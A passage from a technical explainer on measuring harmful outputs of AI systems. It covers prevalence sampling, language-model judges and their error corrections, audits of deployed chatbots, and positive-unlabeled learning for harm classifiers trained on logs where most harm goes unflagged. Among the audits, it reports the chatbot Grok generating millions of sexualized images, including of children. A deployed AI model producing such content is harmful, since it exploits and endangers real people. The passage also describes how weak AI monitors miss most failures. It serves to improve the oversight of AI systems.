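where C is the number of views the post had that day, s is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ε is a small number that keeps the chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. A post with a risk score of 0.8 is then about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular post with a score of 0.02. To get the estimate, the system weights the views of each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability, and divides the total for violating posts by the total for all posts. For a chatbot whose answers have one reader each, C would always be 1 and only the risk score would matter.

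Adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent, which would otherwise require more than three times as many labels. Favoring risky posts even more strongly can widen the interval. With γ at 4, violations made up a fifth of the simulated sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1 because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. Making the risk score much less accurate widened the interval by 63 percent but left the estimate almost unbiased.

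A language model labels the sampled posts. It receives each post's text and images, a policy description that specialists have reviewed, and instructions to return a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest adopts a new metric, the team compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and tests the model on examples that policy specialists have labeled. After launch, people check a random subset of the daily sample, and the team tests the model again on new examples labeled by specialists.

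Pinterest reports that its labeling is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human-only review. In its examples, 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5 to 6.5 percent. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much violating content its other systems miss. It says that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that watched reports alone would often misjudge whether violations were rising.

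### When a language model does the reviewing

A labeling model can miss harmful outputs and can mislabel harmless ones. If it recognizes a share r of the harmful outputs and wrongly labels a share f of the harmless ones, and the true rate of harm is θ, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that accounts for 0.1 percent of views. If a model mislabels 0.1 percent of harmless content as violating, about half of the violations it reports are false.

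In the example log, a model that recognized 90 percent of harmful outputs and mislabeled 1 percent of harmless ones would seem accurate. But it would measure a residual harm rate of 2.3 percent instead of 1.4, and the developer would put coverage at 21 percent instead of 30. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

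*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

With the right error rates, the formula gives the true figure of 1.4 percent. If the developer believed that f was 0.5 percent, the result would be 2.0 percent, and with an f of 1.5 percent it would be 0.9 percent. Measuring f to within half a percentage point takes human labels on about 1,500 harmless outputs, so a labeling model reduces the need for human review but doesn't remove it.

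Those human labels should come from the audit sample itself, because error rates on a test set may differ from those on the sample. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer. The models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's to 4 points higher. A majority vote of three model calls had a recall 5 points lower than the reviewer's and a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower. The reviewer's false-positive rate was therefore at least 2.7%, and an f that high would ruin the estimate for any rare violation. The test set presumably contained far more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. Pinterest avoids this problem by estimating r and f on a random part of the daily sample.

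For Bluesky's random posts, the estimated share of unsafe posts would have depended heavily on the choice of model. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models the full moderation policy and compared their verdicts with human ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found 58 percent of the unsafe posts, but only 31 percent of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Counting its flags would have put the unsafe share at about 4.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent based on the human verdicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have come closer, at 2.9 percent, partly because its misses offset some of its false alarms.

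A model that rarely flags anything causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions, and reports recall of roughly 18 to 22 percent. In one part of the data, the judge flagged nothing. No correction can help there, because the judge would flag nothing whether the failures it can't recognize were rare or common. The paper concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on the true rate.

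### Audits of deployed AI systems

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) checked 20,000 random sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot, for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the product's safety classifier had missed. A language model screened each session several times, and clinicians reviewed the ones it picked out. They confirmed 80 sessions that the classifier had missed, but counted only three failures of the system as a whole. The chatbot can respond well to a user whom the classifier missed, so a missed flag does not necessarily mean a harmful answer.

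Because the clinicians saw only sessions the screening model had picked, these counts leave out anything that both the model and the classifier missed. To check for this, clinicians blindly reviewed 600 random sessions. Six contained suicidal or self-injury content, and in all six the chatbot had provided crisis resources. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 sessions still allows a failure rate of up to 0.5 percent, or 100 failures in 20,000 sessions. The random check suggests failures were uncommon, but it is too small to show that the screening found most of them.

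When an AI system's outputs are public, outsiders can sample them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok had produced between December 29, 2025 and January 8, 2026. According to The New York Times (2026), the group found that about 65 percent were sexualized, and identified 101 sexualized images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total as 4.6 million images, so each sampled image represented about 230. The group estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. Sampling error alone gives the estimate for children a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI-assisted labeling adds further error. The group sampled from all of the images, so its figures describe prevalence. Estimating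 coverage would also require a record of which images someone had flagged.

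## Counting unflagged outputs as acceptable

Developers often skip the audit and train on the log as it stands, labeling every unflagged output acceptable. The case for doing so rests on four premises. First, harm is rare, so nearly all of the labels are correct. Second, reviewing every output would cost too much. Third, a few wrong labels among tens of thousands of right ones do little damage. Fourth, a classifier needs many examples of ordinary traffic to learn what normal outputs look like, and the unflagged outputs provide them without further review.

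Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary traffic, but flags are even rarer. Counting unflagged outputs as acceptable would mislabel 1,400 of the 2,000 harmful outputs from the example log in the training data.

Review is also expensive. Lin and colleagues had two people look at each ToxicChat prompt, and they did the labeling themselves because they didn't want to show crowdworkers text that might contain personal information. The expense is a reason to leave outputs unread, but it doesn't affect which label an unread output should get. A developer who can't afford to review 99,400 outputs may still be able to review 500.

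That leaves the claims about wrong labels and about ordinary traffic, which are harder to assess.

### What the classifier learns

Take all the outputs that share the same features x, and suppose that a share q of them have flags. If the classifier gives each of them the score f, the average penalty is

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f),

which is smallest when f = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the classifier therefore learns the probability of a flag. If no flag is false, that probability is

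P(flag | x) = e(x) P(harmful | x).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a general formula for labels that can be wrong in either direction. The equation above is the special case in which only harmful outputs get wrong labels.

Under SCAR, every harmful output is equally likely to be flagged, so the learned score is c · P(harmful | x). Multiplying every probability by c doesn't change their order, so the classifier still ranks outputs correctly. But coverage, c, is 0.3 in the example log, so even an output that is certainly harmful scores only 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 catches nothing. The developer might not notice, because a classifier that labels every output acceptable matches 99.4 percent of the log's labels.

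Lowering the threshold solves this. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a true probability of one half, so a developer who knew the coverage, c, could put the threshold there. The audit of 500 outputs placed c between 17 and 52 percent, so the threshold would be between about 0.09 and 0.26. Ovalle and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by the number of alarms reviewers can handle. A team that does this doesn't need to know c, because it uses only the order of the scores. PU learning offers more systematic corrections.

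A developer can also escape the ceiling of 0.3 by training on a more balanced sample, perhaps without having noticed it. Suppose the training set contains all 600 flagged outputs and 2,400 unflagged ones drawn at random, of which about 34 are harmful. The sample keeps every flagged output but only 2.4 percent of the unflagged ones, so the score of a certainly harmful output becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.024) ≈ 0.95.

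A threshold of 0.5 now works, but it catches any output with more than about an 8 percent chance of being harmful, so the developer will see many more false alarms than they would expect from a threshold of 0.5. The new scores still rank the outputs in the same order.

### When the order reverses

When the SCAR assumption fails, the classifier can also rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose one output is certainly harmful, but people flag that kind of harm only 5 percent of the time. Its score is 0.05. A second output has only a 10 percent chance of being harmful, but people flag that kind of harm 90 percent of the time, so its score is 0.09. The classifier ranks the second output above the first, even though the first is ten times as likely to be harmful.

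The same thing happens in the version of the example log where 54 percent of abusive outputs and 6 percent of polite ones are flagged. A calm set of instructions for fraud scores 0.06 even if it is certainly harmful, the same as a heated output with an 11 percent chance of being abusive. Reviewers who worked down the list from the highest score would reach the fraud instructions only after all the heated outputs with a higher chance of being abusive, most of which might be harmless.

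No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the fraud also flags the heated outputs. Balanced sampling doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help, since the classifier would only learn the wrong scores more precisely.

The order survives if the chance of a flag never falls as the probability of harm rises. Menon and colleagues prove a related result for labels that can be wrong in both directions, if mistakes are most common in borderline cases. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more errors on harder examples. The assumption would suit a log in which reviewers read everything and sometimes misjudged a rude joke. It doesn't fit the fraud instructions, which any reviewer would recognize as harmful but hardly anyone refers for review.

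All of this describes a classifier that fits the flags perfectly. A real classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model and may generalize from flagged harms to others, as Vicuna seemed to do in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. It could then rank the fraud higher than the formula implies. But each unflagged fraud in the training set is labeled "acceptable", so the longer the developer trains on such data, the more closely the classifier should follow the formula.

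### Scoring a detector against the flags

Developers also use the labels to test classifiers, usually by measuring their precision and recall. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100 and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a perfect detector catches all 2,000 harmful outputs in the example log and nothing else. Only 600 of them have flags, so its precision measured against the log's labels is 30 percent. The other 1,400 count as false alarms. They make up 1.4 percent of the unflagged outputs, so a team that counted unflagged outputs as acceptable and tolerated false alarms on at most 1 percent of them would reject the detector.

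Under SCAR, a developer could still use the results to compare detectors. Every detector's measured precision would be its true precision multiplied by the same factor, c, and its measured recall would be right on average. But if people flag abusive outputs more often than polite harmful ones, the comparison can be badly misleading. The table adds two worse detectors, one that catches only the 1,000 abusive outputs and one that has learned to reproduce the past flags exactly.

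| Detector | Harmful outputs caught | True F1 | Precision against flags | Recall against flags | F1 against flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2,000 | 100 | 30% | 100% | 46 |
| Abuse only | 1,000 | 67 | 54% | 90% | 68 |
| Copies past flags | 600 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The ranking is exactly backwards. A developer who relied on it would choose the detector that misses 70 percent of the harm.

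Biologists face a similar problem when they predict which proteins interact. Databases list known interactions, and researchers commonly use random unlisted pairs as negative examples, since only about one pair in 300 to 1,500 interacts. Wang and Ganapathiraju (2015), in *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets*, tested this practice on yeast, whose interactions are unusually well known. They pretended that scientists had discovered only 5,008 of its 82,593 interactions, and trained and tested a classifier on the resulting labels.

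On a test set where 0.4 percent of pairs had a positive label, the classifier scored 0.044 on a measure that summarizes precision at every level of recall, with 1 as the maximum. When the researchers corrected the test labels, its score rose to 0.050. A classifier trained and tested on correct labels scored 0.046. Training on the wrong labels had done no visible harm, but testing on them had lowered the classifier's score by about an eighth. With 10 percent positives in the test set, the wrong test labels lowered the score less, from 0.284 to 0.279.

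The training result supports the premise that a few wrong labels do little damage. But the training set had only four negatives for each positive, and fewer than 1 in 200 of those negatives were actually interactions, so correctly labeled interactions far outnumbered mislabeled ones. In the example log as it stands, by contrast, mislabeled harmful outputs outnumber flagged ones by more than two to one. The yeast classifiers were also poor, so the experiment is weak evidence of how wrong labels would affect a good classifier.

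### Experiments with wrong labels in training

Drug research provides a more direct test. In *Generative Retrieval for Reverse Target Fishing with a Proteome-Scale Benchmark*, Deng, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which human proteins a molecule binds to or affects. Their training data list about 1.3 proteins per molecule, out of 20,431 candidates, and many of the unlisted molecule-protein pairs are untested.

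The researchers hid 41,290 known molecule-protein pairs, about 11 percent of the total, and trained a model to rank each molecule's listed proteins above its unlisted ones, so the hidden pairs counted as wrong answers. In a second run, they excluded the hidden pairs from these comparisons but didn't label them as correct. On 198 new molecules, the average share of known targets among the model's top 50 guesses rose from 31.3 to 33.4 percent. Excluding the same number of other unlisted pairs didn't bring the same gain, so the improvement came from removing wrong negatives, not just from having fewer negatives.

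The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the test was also mild. The researchers hid pairs at random and kept at least one listed pair for every molecule and protein in the training data. In a log of AI outputs, most harmful outputs may be unflagged, and some kinds of harm may have no flagged examples.

The same paper contains some evidence in the convention's favor. One of the models it compares, ConPLex, trains on random unlisted pairs with an outright negative label. It placed 46.5 percent of known targets in its top 50, compared with 34 to 41 percent for three models that learn by ranking. ConPLex also has a different design and uses different protein data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, counting unknown pairs as negative clearly didn't prevent it from competing. (It did less well at placing targets in the top 10.)

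In an earlier paper, *On the Unreported-Profile-is-Negative Assumption for Predictive Cheminformatics*, Lan, Chandrasekaran and Huan (2017) criticize the same convention in chemistry. Some chemical databases record only positive results, and researchers often assume that a drug doesn't bind to any protein missing from its entry. Lan et al. first hid a growing share of the positive values in artificial data, and accuracy generally fell as they hid more. They then used the listed enzymes of 203 real drugs to predict whether each drug binds to each of ten other proteins. A method that filled in likely missing entries while it learned was more accurate than the convention in nine of the ten tasks, by an average of 2 percentage points across all ten. A simpler method that filled the gaps before learning gained only half a point.

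These results are weaker than they look. Lan and colleagues report each method's best result over a range of settings, which favors the gap-filling methods because they had more settings to try. The gaps were also in the inputs, the facts about a drug that the model used to make its prediction, whereas in a log of AI outputs the input text is complete and the gap is in the label. The study shows that counting missing facts as negative can reduce accuracy, but it can't show how much accuracy a harm classifier loses from missing flags.

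*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a test of how wrong labels affect safety classifiers, and the results seem reassuring. Na trained LeanGuard, a small classifier that checks prompts and responses, on 127,465 labeled conversations after flipping some of the labels at random. Its average F1 on public benchmarks fell from 83.0 with no labels flipped to 80.6 with 30 percent flipped, a loss of 0.81 points for each 10 percent. A smaller model of a different design lost 1.55 points for each 10 percent.

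A developer could lose more than they would expect from the example log's 1.4 percent error rate, because missing flags affect only harmful outputs and mislabel 1,400 of the 2,000 in the log. The noise in Na's test was symmetric, meaning that harmful and harmless labels were equally likely to flip. If 10 percent of the log's labels flipped that way, only about 200 harmful outputs would have the wrong label, even though far more labels would be wrong in total.

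The two kinds of error also affect the scores differently. With 30 percent symmetric noise, a certainly harmful output scores 0.7 and a certainly harmless one scores 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. With 30 percent coverage and no false flags, the scores are 0.3 and 0, so the same threshold misses the harmful output. Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold of 0.5 stays correct even if the chance of a flipped label varies from output to output, as long as that chance is always below one half and doesn't depend on whether the output is really harmful.

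Other thresholds don't have this protection. With 10 percent symmetric noise, a developer who wants to catch every output with more than a 20 percent chance of harm has to set the threshold at 0.26 instead of 0.20. Random flips also affect all kinds of harm equally, so Na's test doesn't cover cases where nearly all examples of one kind have the wrong label.

### ToxicChat's unread prompts

Counting unflagged outputs as acceptable is much safer when a sensitive check has already removed most of the harmful ones. In 2023, Lin and colleagues relied on an automatic scorer as that check when they labeled 4,668 ToxicChat prompts non-toxic without reading them.

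In the trial by Lin and colleagues, the scorer missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 11 percent for the miss rate. If the scorer checked about 550 toxic prompts in all, as the trial suggests, then between 0 and about 60 of them went into the dataset as non-toxic. This range may be too low, because Lin and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same 720 trial prompts. They wanted toxic prompts to make up at most 1 percent of each band of scores below the cutoff, and a cutoff that meets this target on one small batch may do worse on the next.

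Even 60 mistakes would be only 1.3 percent of the unread prompts, about the same as the 1.4 percent of unflagged outputs in the example log that are harmful. But human annotators would still have seen nearly nine tenths of the toxic prompts, while flags caught only three tenths of the harmful outputs in the log. A developer who knew only the error rate among the unflagged texts would think the two datasets were equally reliable.

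Lin and colleagues also scored detectors only on the test prompts that people had read and labeled. This kept detectors from losing points for recognizing toxic prompts that the automatic scorer had missed, but it also left out any false alarms on the unread prompts, so a detector's precision on ordinary traffic could be lower than the published figure. The researchers expected excluding the unread prompts to make little or no difference. They had also labeled a second batch of 2,756 prompts by hand, so the test included some prompts that the scorer hadn't found suspicious.

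### Ordinary traffic and known harmless examples

ToxicChat also offers some evidence that ordinary traffic is useful for training. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on a random half of the dataset, which would have included many of the unread prompts, and it reached an F1 of 72. The same model scored only 43 when trained on six other datasets combined, most of them drawn from sources such as social media and film reviews. The real traffic included realistic toxic prompts as well as harmless ones, so the higher score can't be attributed to the harmless prompts alone.

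Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with harmful subjects, so a classifier trained on it mainly learns easy distinctions. If the classifier has seen poisons mentioned only in flagged outputs, it may learn to treat every mention of poison as harmful. To learn otherwise, it also needs training on harmless outputs about dangerous subjects, such as advice on storing bleach safely.

A log may contain unflagged outputs that closely resemble flagged ones, but labeling them acceptable without checking is risky. If the error rate were the same as for the Bluesky posts that most resembled flagged ones, about a third of these labels would be wrong. The classifier needs correct labels on these examples to learn the boundary between acceptable and harmful outputs.

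A developer can instead add examples known to be harmless. The example log has 400 outputs that reviewers examined and passed. Each had seemed suspicious enough to be sent for review, so they probably include some of the difficult cases that ordinary traffic lacks. An audit of 500 unflagged outputs would add about 493 more confirmed harmless examples, most of them ordinary.

Another option is to have a language model write harmless examples. One team tried this while building classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. It listed permitted topics, including household chemicals, cooking and school chemistry, and had a model generate conversations about them. The team then trained classifiers with and without these conversations, using the same other benign text in both versions. Adding the conversations improved the classifiers' ability to catch harmful material by more than 40 percent.

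Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch harm because the team set its thresholds based on how often the classifiers raised false alarms on harmless queries. A classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry raises fewer false alarms, so the team could use a lower threshold and catch more of the harmful material. The experiment shows that a pool of benign text can leave out harmless examples that a classifier needs. It doesn't measure the damage from wrong labels, because neither version relied on the absence of flags in a log.

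A developer with enough examples known to be harmless could use them to replace the unflagged outputs that most resemble flagged ones. This would remove many harmful outputs that were wrongly labeled acceptable, if their harms are similar to those people already flag. Outputs with kinds of harm that nobody flags would stay in the training set, labeled acceptable.

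## Treating unflagged outputs as unknown: learning from flagged examples and an unlabeled remainder

A developer who treats unflagged outputs as unknown can still learn from them. PU learning compares the flagged outputs, which serve as its positives, with the unlabeled mixture, so it doesn't need any outputs confirmed as harmless. If investment pitches make up 10% of the flagged outputs but only 0.1% of the unlabeled ones, a pitch is more likely than most outputs to be harmful. How likely depends on how much harm the mixture contains, which can't be determined from the comparison alone. PU methods therefore also need a figure for either prevalence, π, or coverage, c. The developer can calculate one from the other because the flag rate, which they can measure by counting flags, equals πc.

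### Dividing the scores by coverage

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start with an ordinary classifier, trained as if every unflagged output were acceptable. Under SCAR, its scores are too low by a factor of c, so dividing by c corrects them:

P(harmful | x) = P(flag | x) / c.

To estimate c, the developer sets aside a random part of the log before training, then averages the classifier's scores over the flagged outputs in that part. If outputs like the flagged ones are always harmful, the example log contains about seven similar unflagged outputs for every three flagged ones, so the correct score for each is 0.3. The developer has to use held-out outputs because a classifier can memorize the flagged outputs it trained on and score them near 1, which would make coverage look almost complete.

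This estimate assumes that outputs like the flagged ones are always harmful. That assumption can fail if reviewers flagged some texts because of context that the classifier's features don't capture. If outputs like the flagged ones are harmful only 80 percent of the time, the held-out scores will average 0.24 instead of 0.3. The developer would then underestimate coverage and overestimate prevalence, at 2.5 percent instead of 2. An output that is certainly harmful would get a corrected score of 0.3 / 0.24 = 1.25, which is a useful warning because a probability can't exceed 1. The method also needs scores that match real frequencies, which many classifiers produce only after further adjustment.

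Elkan and Noto tested the correction on 2,453 records from a specialized database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. Their unlabeled set was 4,906 records from a general protein database, and earlier manual work had shown that 348 of these belonged in the specialized database. Coverage was therefore 87.6 percent, and their estimates came within 0.15 percent of that figure. The corrected classifier reached an F1 of 93.1, compared with 94.7 for one trained on the true labels. But the test was easy, because coverage was almost three times that of the example log and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of protein almost perfectly.

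### Building the correction into training

Developers can also correct the training penalty instead of the finished scores. Write L₁ = −log f(x) for the penalty when an output counts as harmful, and L₀ = −log(1 − f(x)) for the penalty when it counts as harmless. With a label for every output, the developer would minimize the average penalty, or risk,

R = π · E_harmful[L₁] + (1 − π) · E_harmless[L₀],

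where E stands for an average over the outputs named. Without confirmed harmless outputs, the developer can't calculate the last term directly. But the outputs as a whole are a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, so

E_all[L₀] = π · E_harmful[L₀] + (1 − π) · E_harmless[L₀].

Solving this for the harmless term and substituting it into the risk gives

R = π · E_harmful[L₁] + E_all[L₀] − π · E_harmful[L₀].

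This version treats every output as harmless and then subtracts the part of the penalty that comes from harmful ones. Under SCAR, the flagged outputs are a fair sample of the harmful ones, so the developer can use their average penalties to estimate that part. The resulting risk estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the risk that full labels would give.

In the example log, each of the 600 flagged outputs represents 2,000 / 600 = 3⅓ harmful ones, so it counts 3⅓ times as a harmful example. As a harmless example, it counts 1 − 3⅓ = −2⅓ times, because it is counted once as part of the whole log and then subtracted 3⅓ times. The harmful examples then add up to 2,000. The harmless ones add up to the 99,400 unflagged outputs minus 600 × 2⅓ = 1,400, or 98,000. Both totals are correct, although nobody has identified any of the 1,400 unflagged harmful outputs.

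With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible classifier, this method gives the same scores as dividing by c. In practice, the negative weights let the classifier lower its estimated risk without limit by scoring flagged outputs ever closer to 1. Each flagged output has a weight of −2⅓ as a harmless example, and L₀ grows without limit as the output's score approaches 1. A simple model can't easily exploit this, because raising the score of one flagged output also raises the scores of similar unflagged ones, which adds a penalty for each. A large neural network can memorize the 600 flagged outputs, score them near 1 and score everything else near 0. Its estimated risk would then be far below zero, even though it would catch no new harm.

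Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fix this with a floor:

R = π · E_flagged[L₁] + max(0, E_all[L₀] − π · E_flagged[L₀]).

The quantity after the comma estimates the penalty on harmless outputs. The true penalty can't be negative, so if the estimate falls below zero, the classifier must be overfitting. The training algorithm checks the estimate on each small batch of examples, and when it is too low, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing. The floor makes the estimator slightly biased because it can only raise the estimate, but the bias shrinks quickly as the amount of data grows.

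Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a neural network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the unbiased estimator, the network at first classified new digits better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all correctly labeled, but it ended up worse. With the floor, it ended up better than both. About half the digits were even, so the experiment doesn't show how well the floor works when only 2 percent of examples are positive. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a different loss for datasets where one class is much rarer and the hidden positives are hard to tell from negatives.

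Theory suggests that a large log can make up for the missing labels. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, under certain conditions, PU learning has a tighter error guarantee than ordinary training when

π / √(number flagged) + 1 / √(number unlabeled) < (1 − π) / √(number confirmed harmless).

For the example log, the left side is about 0.004. By this measure, a developer would need more than 60,000 confirmed harmless outputs for ordinary training to have the better guarantee. That is a strong argument for using the unlabeled outputs, but the result requires a fairly simple model, an exact value for π, and SCAR.

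### What belongs in the unlabeled set

The derivation averages L₀ over all outputs, including flagged ones. If a developer removes the flagged outputs from the log, harmful outputs make up a smaller share of what remains. In the example, their share falls from 2 percent in the whole log to 1.4 percent in the remainder. Applied to the remainder, the formula still subtracts the penalty for a 2 percent share, which is too much. The scores come out too high, and an output with a 50 percent chance of being harmful scores about 0.58. The error grows as reviewers flag more of the harmful outputs. If they had flagged 90 percent, harmful outputs would make up only 0.2 percent of the remainder, and the formula would subtract about ten times too much.

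Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that researchers had generally overlooked this mismatch when comparing methods. They correct it by putting the flagged examples back into the unlabeled set when calculating L₀, while still using them as positives. On one image task, this raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 80.2 to 85.9 percent and the non-negative method's from 82.0 to 85.5 percent. The correction also helped in most of their other comparisons.

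A developer shouldn't add the flagged outputs to the unlabeled set if that set is already a random sample of all traffic and the flagged outputs were collected separately. In that case, the ratio of flagged to unlabeled examples also doesn't measure the real flag rate. Nor does the ratio in a log whose owner deletes ordinary chats after a month but keeps flagged ones for years. For such a log, the developer needs the flag rate from a separate count made before the deletions.

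Wang and colleagues compared 17 methods and found that none was best on every dataset and measure, and that some early, simple ones did well. They also criticize the common practice of tuning PU methods on a validation set with confirmed negatives. A developer with no confirmed negatives can't do this, so the methods may perform worse in use than in published results. They suggest instead measuring how often a classifier ranks a random flagged example above a random unlabeled one. Under SCAR, this measure puts classifiers in the right order without a value for π. But if users mostly flag abuse, it favors classifiers that are good at finding abuse.

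### Two logs that look the same

The example log's flag rate fits a prevalence of 2 percent or 6 percent equally well, and the text of the outputs doesn't provide a way to decide between them. Suppose the log contains 6,000 investment pitches, including all 600 flagged outputs, and the recorded features are the same for every pitch.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent pitches | 2,000 | 6,000 |
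| Honest pitches | 4,000 | 0 |
| Flagged pitches | 600 | 600 |
| Coverage | 30% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 2% | 6% |
| Chance that a pitch is harmful | 33% | 100% |

The developer sees the same 6,000 pitches and the same 600 flags in both logs. A classifier that learns the flags perfectly gives every pitch a score of 0.1. Elkan and Noto's method would use that score as its estimate of coverage, which implies that every pitch is fraudulent. This is correct for log B but three times the true prevalence in log A. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two logs would still match.

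Even under SCAR, a developer can infer from this log only that prevalence is between 0.6 percent, if every harmful output was flagged, and 6 percent, if every pitch is harmful. PU methods scale their scores by the prevalence estimate, so a developer who used 6 percent when the true figure was 2 percent would triple every score, capped at 1, and block the honest pitches along with the fraudulent ones.

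Bekker and Davis list four assumptions, each of which would be enough to determine the prevalence of harmful outputs. The strongest is that harmful and harmless outputs never overlap, so no honest pitch could look like a fraud. A weaker one requires only a recognizable group of outputs, called an anchor set, in which everything is harmful. For example, if the log contained 200 copies of a known phishing email and 60 had flags, coverage would be 30 percent. A more general version allows any function of the features to define the group. The weakest assumption, called irreducibility, is that no group of harmless outputs has the same mix of features as the harmful ones. Log A violates it, because its 4,000 honest pitches are indistinguishable from its frauds. A method that relies on irreducibility would estimate the highest prevalence consistent with the data, which here is 6 percent.

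These assumptions are about which outputs are harmful, and they don't replace SCAR. In the version of the example log where 54 percent of abusive outputs and 6 percent of polite frauds get flags, the true prevalence is 2 percent. An anchor set of abusive outputs would give an estimate of 0.6 / 0.54 = 1.1 percent, and an anchor set of polite frauds would give 10 percent.

An audit sample avoids these assumptions by measuring prevalence directly. Among 500 random unflagged outputs, reviewers would find about 7 harmful ones in log A and about 27 in log B. To recognize them, reviewers would need information that the classifier's features leave out, such as whether the company in a pitch exists. An audit of this size is too small to estimate π precisely, but it can easily rule out one of these two logs.

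### Harm that flagged examples don't resemble

Even an exact value for π doesn't help PU learning find harm that people rarely flag. The example log contains 1,000 abusive outputs and 1,000 polite fraudulent ones, of which people flagged 540 and 60. An estimator that assumes SCAR counts each flagged output 3⅓ times, so it behaves as if the log contained 1,800 abusive outputs and 200 polite harmful ones. It also divides every output's probability of being flagged by the same c, 0.3, which leaves the outputs in the same wrong order. A certainly harmful piece of fraud advice scores 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 misses it, while a heated output with only a 28 percent chance of being abusive scores 0.5 and is caught.

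If the developer knew the flagging propensity of each kind, the correction would work. Bekker and Davis give a version of the risk estimator in which each flagged output counts 1 / e(x) times. Each flagged abusive output would then count 1.85 times and each polite one 16.7 times, so each kind would total 1,000. However, a few unusual examples among the 60 polite ones could strongly affect the classifier. The developer would also have to estimate the propensities, and an audit of 500 unflagged outputs would turn up only about 2 abusive and 5 polite harmful outputs, too few for a good estimate. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for biased flags either require estimates of these propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about them.

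Weighting can't help if a kind of harm has no flags, and some PU methods would then mislabel it as harmless. Bekker and Davis describe "two-step" techniques that first pick out unlabeled examples that look reliably negative and then train on those. In one of them, the developer hides some flagged outputs in the unlabeled set as "spies" and trains a classifier to tell the remaining flagged outputs from the unlabeled ones. Every unlabeled output that scores below all the spies then counts as harmless. When harmful and harmless outputs are clearly different, this can be more robust to uneven flagging than methods that assume SCAR. But if no one has flagged politely worded fraud advice, it may look nothing like the spies, and the method would add it to the harmless examples with high confidence.

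*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, a classifier can learn to detect harm unlike anything in the flagged set. The method needs two unlabeled sets, such as last year's log and this year's, along with flags from last year. One version uses PU learning on last year's log to estimate how likely each output is to be harmless, then weights the outputs by these estimates so that the log approximates harmless traffic. It then compares this year's log with the weighted log and treats whatever is left over as harmful, even if it has nothing in common with last year's harm.

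That last step is valid only if harmless traffic hasn't changed. The developer also has to know the prevalence in both logs, and last year's flags must be representative of last year's harm. The method is therefore designed for new kinds of harm, not kinds that people were already failing to flag. If people failed to flag polite fraud last year, the first step would count it as harmless, and the second step would not single it out this year.

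When the conditions hold, the method can work well. In one test, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained classifiers to separate odd digits from even ones, but labeled only some 7s and 9s as positives. The non-negative estimator of Kiryo and colleagues misclassified 35.1 percent of new digits, while the best of Hammoudeh and Lowd's new methods misclassified 7.1 percent. A classifier trained with labels for the test population misclassified 2.8 percent. When the labeled digits were representative, the error rate was 5.5 percent for Kiryo and colleagues' estimator and at least 10 percent for the new methods.

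A test on email spam was more realistic. The classifiers learned from labeled 2005 spam and were tested on 2007 emails, half of which were spam. The legitimate emails had changed too, from mostly Enron messages to mostly messages from a university server. Depending on the share of spam in the 2005 set, the best new method misclassified 25.1 to 29.3 percent of emails, compared with 40.5 to 41.1 percent for the non-negative estimator. A classifier trained on labeled 2007 emails misclassified only 0.6 percent.

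The gap would probably be worse for an AI company's log, because at a prevalence of 2 percent, even a small change in harmless traffic could outweigh all of the new harm. If the company launched a coding feature that produced 5 percent of this year's outputs, the method would find more new harmless text than harmful text and could not distinguish the two.

### Uses on harmful content so far

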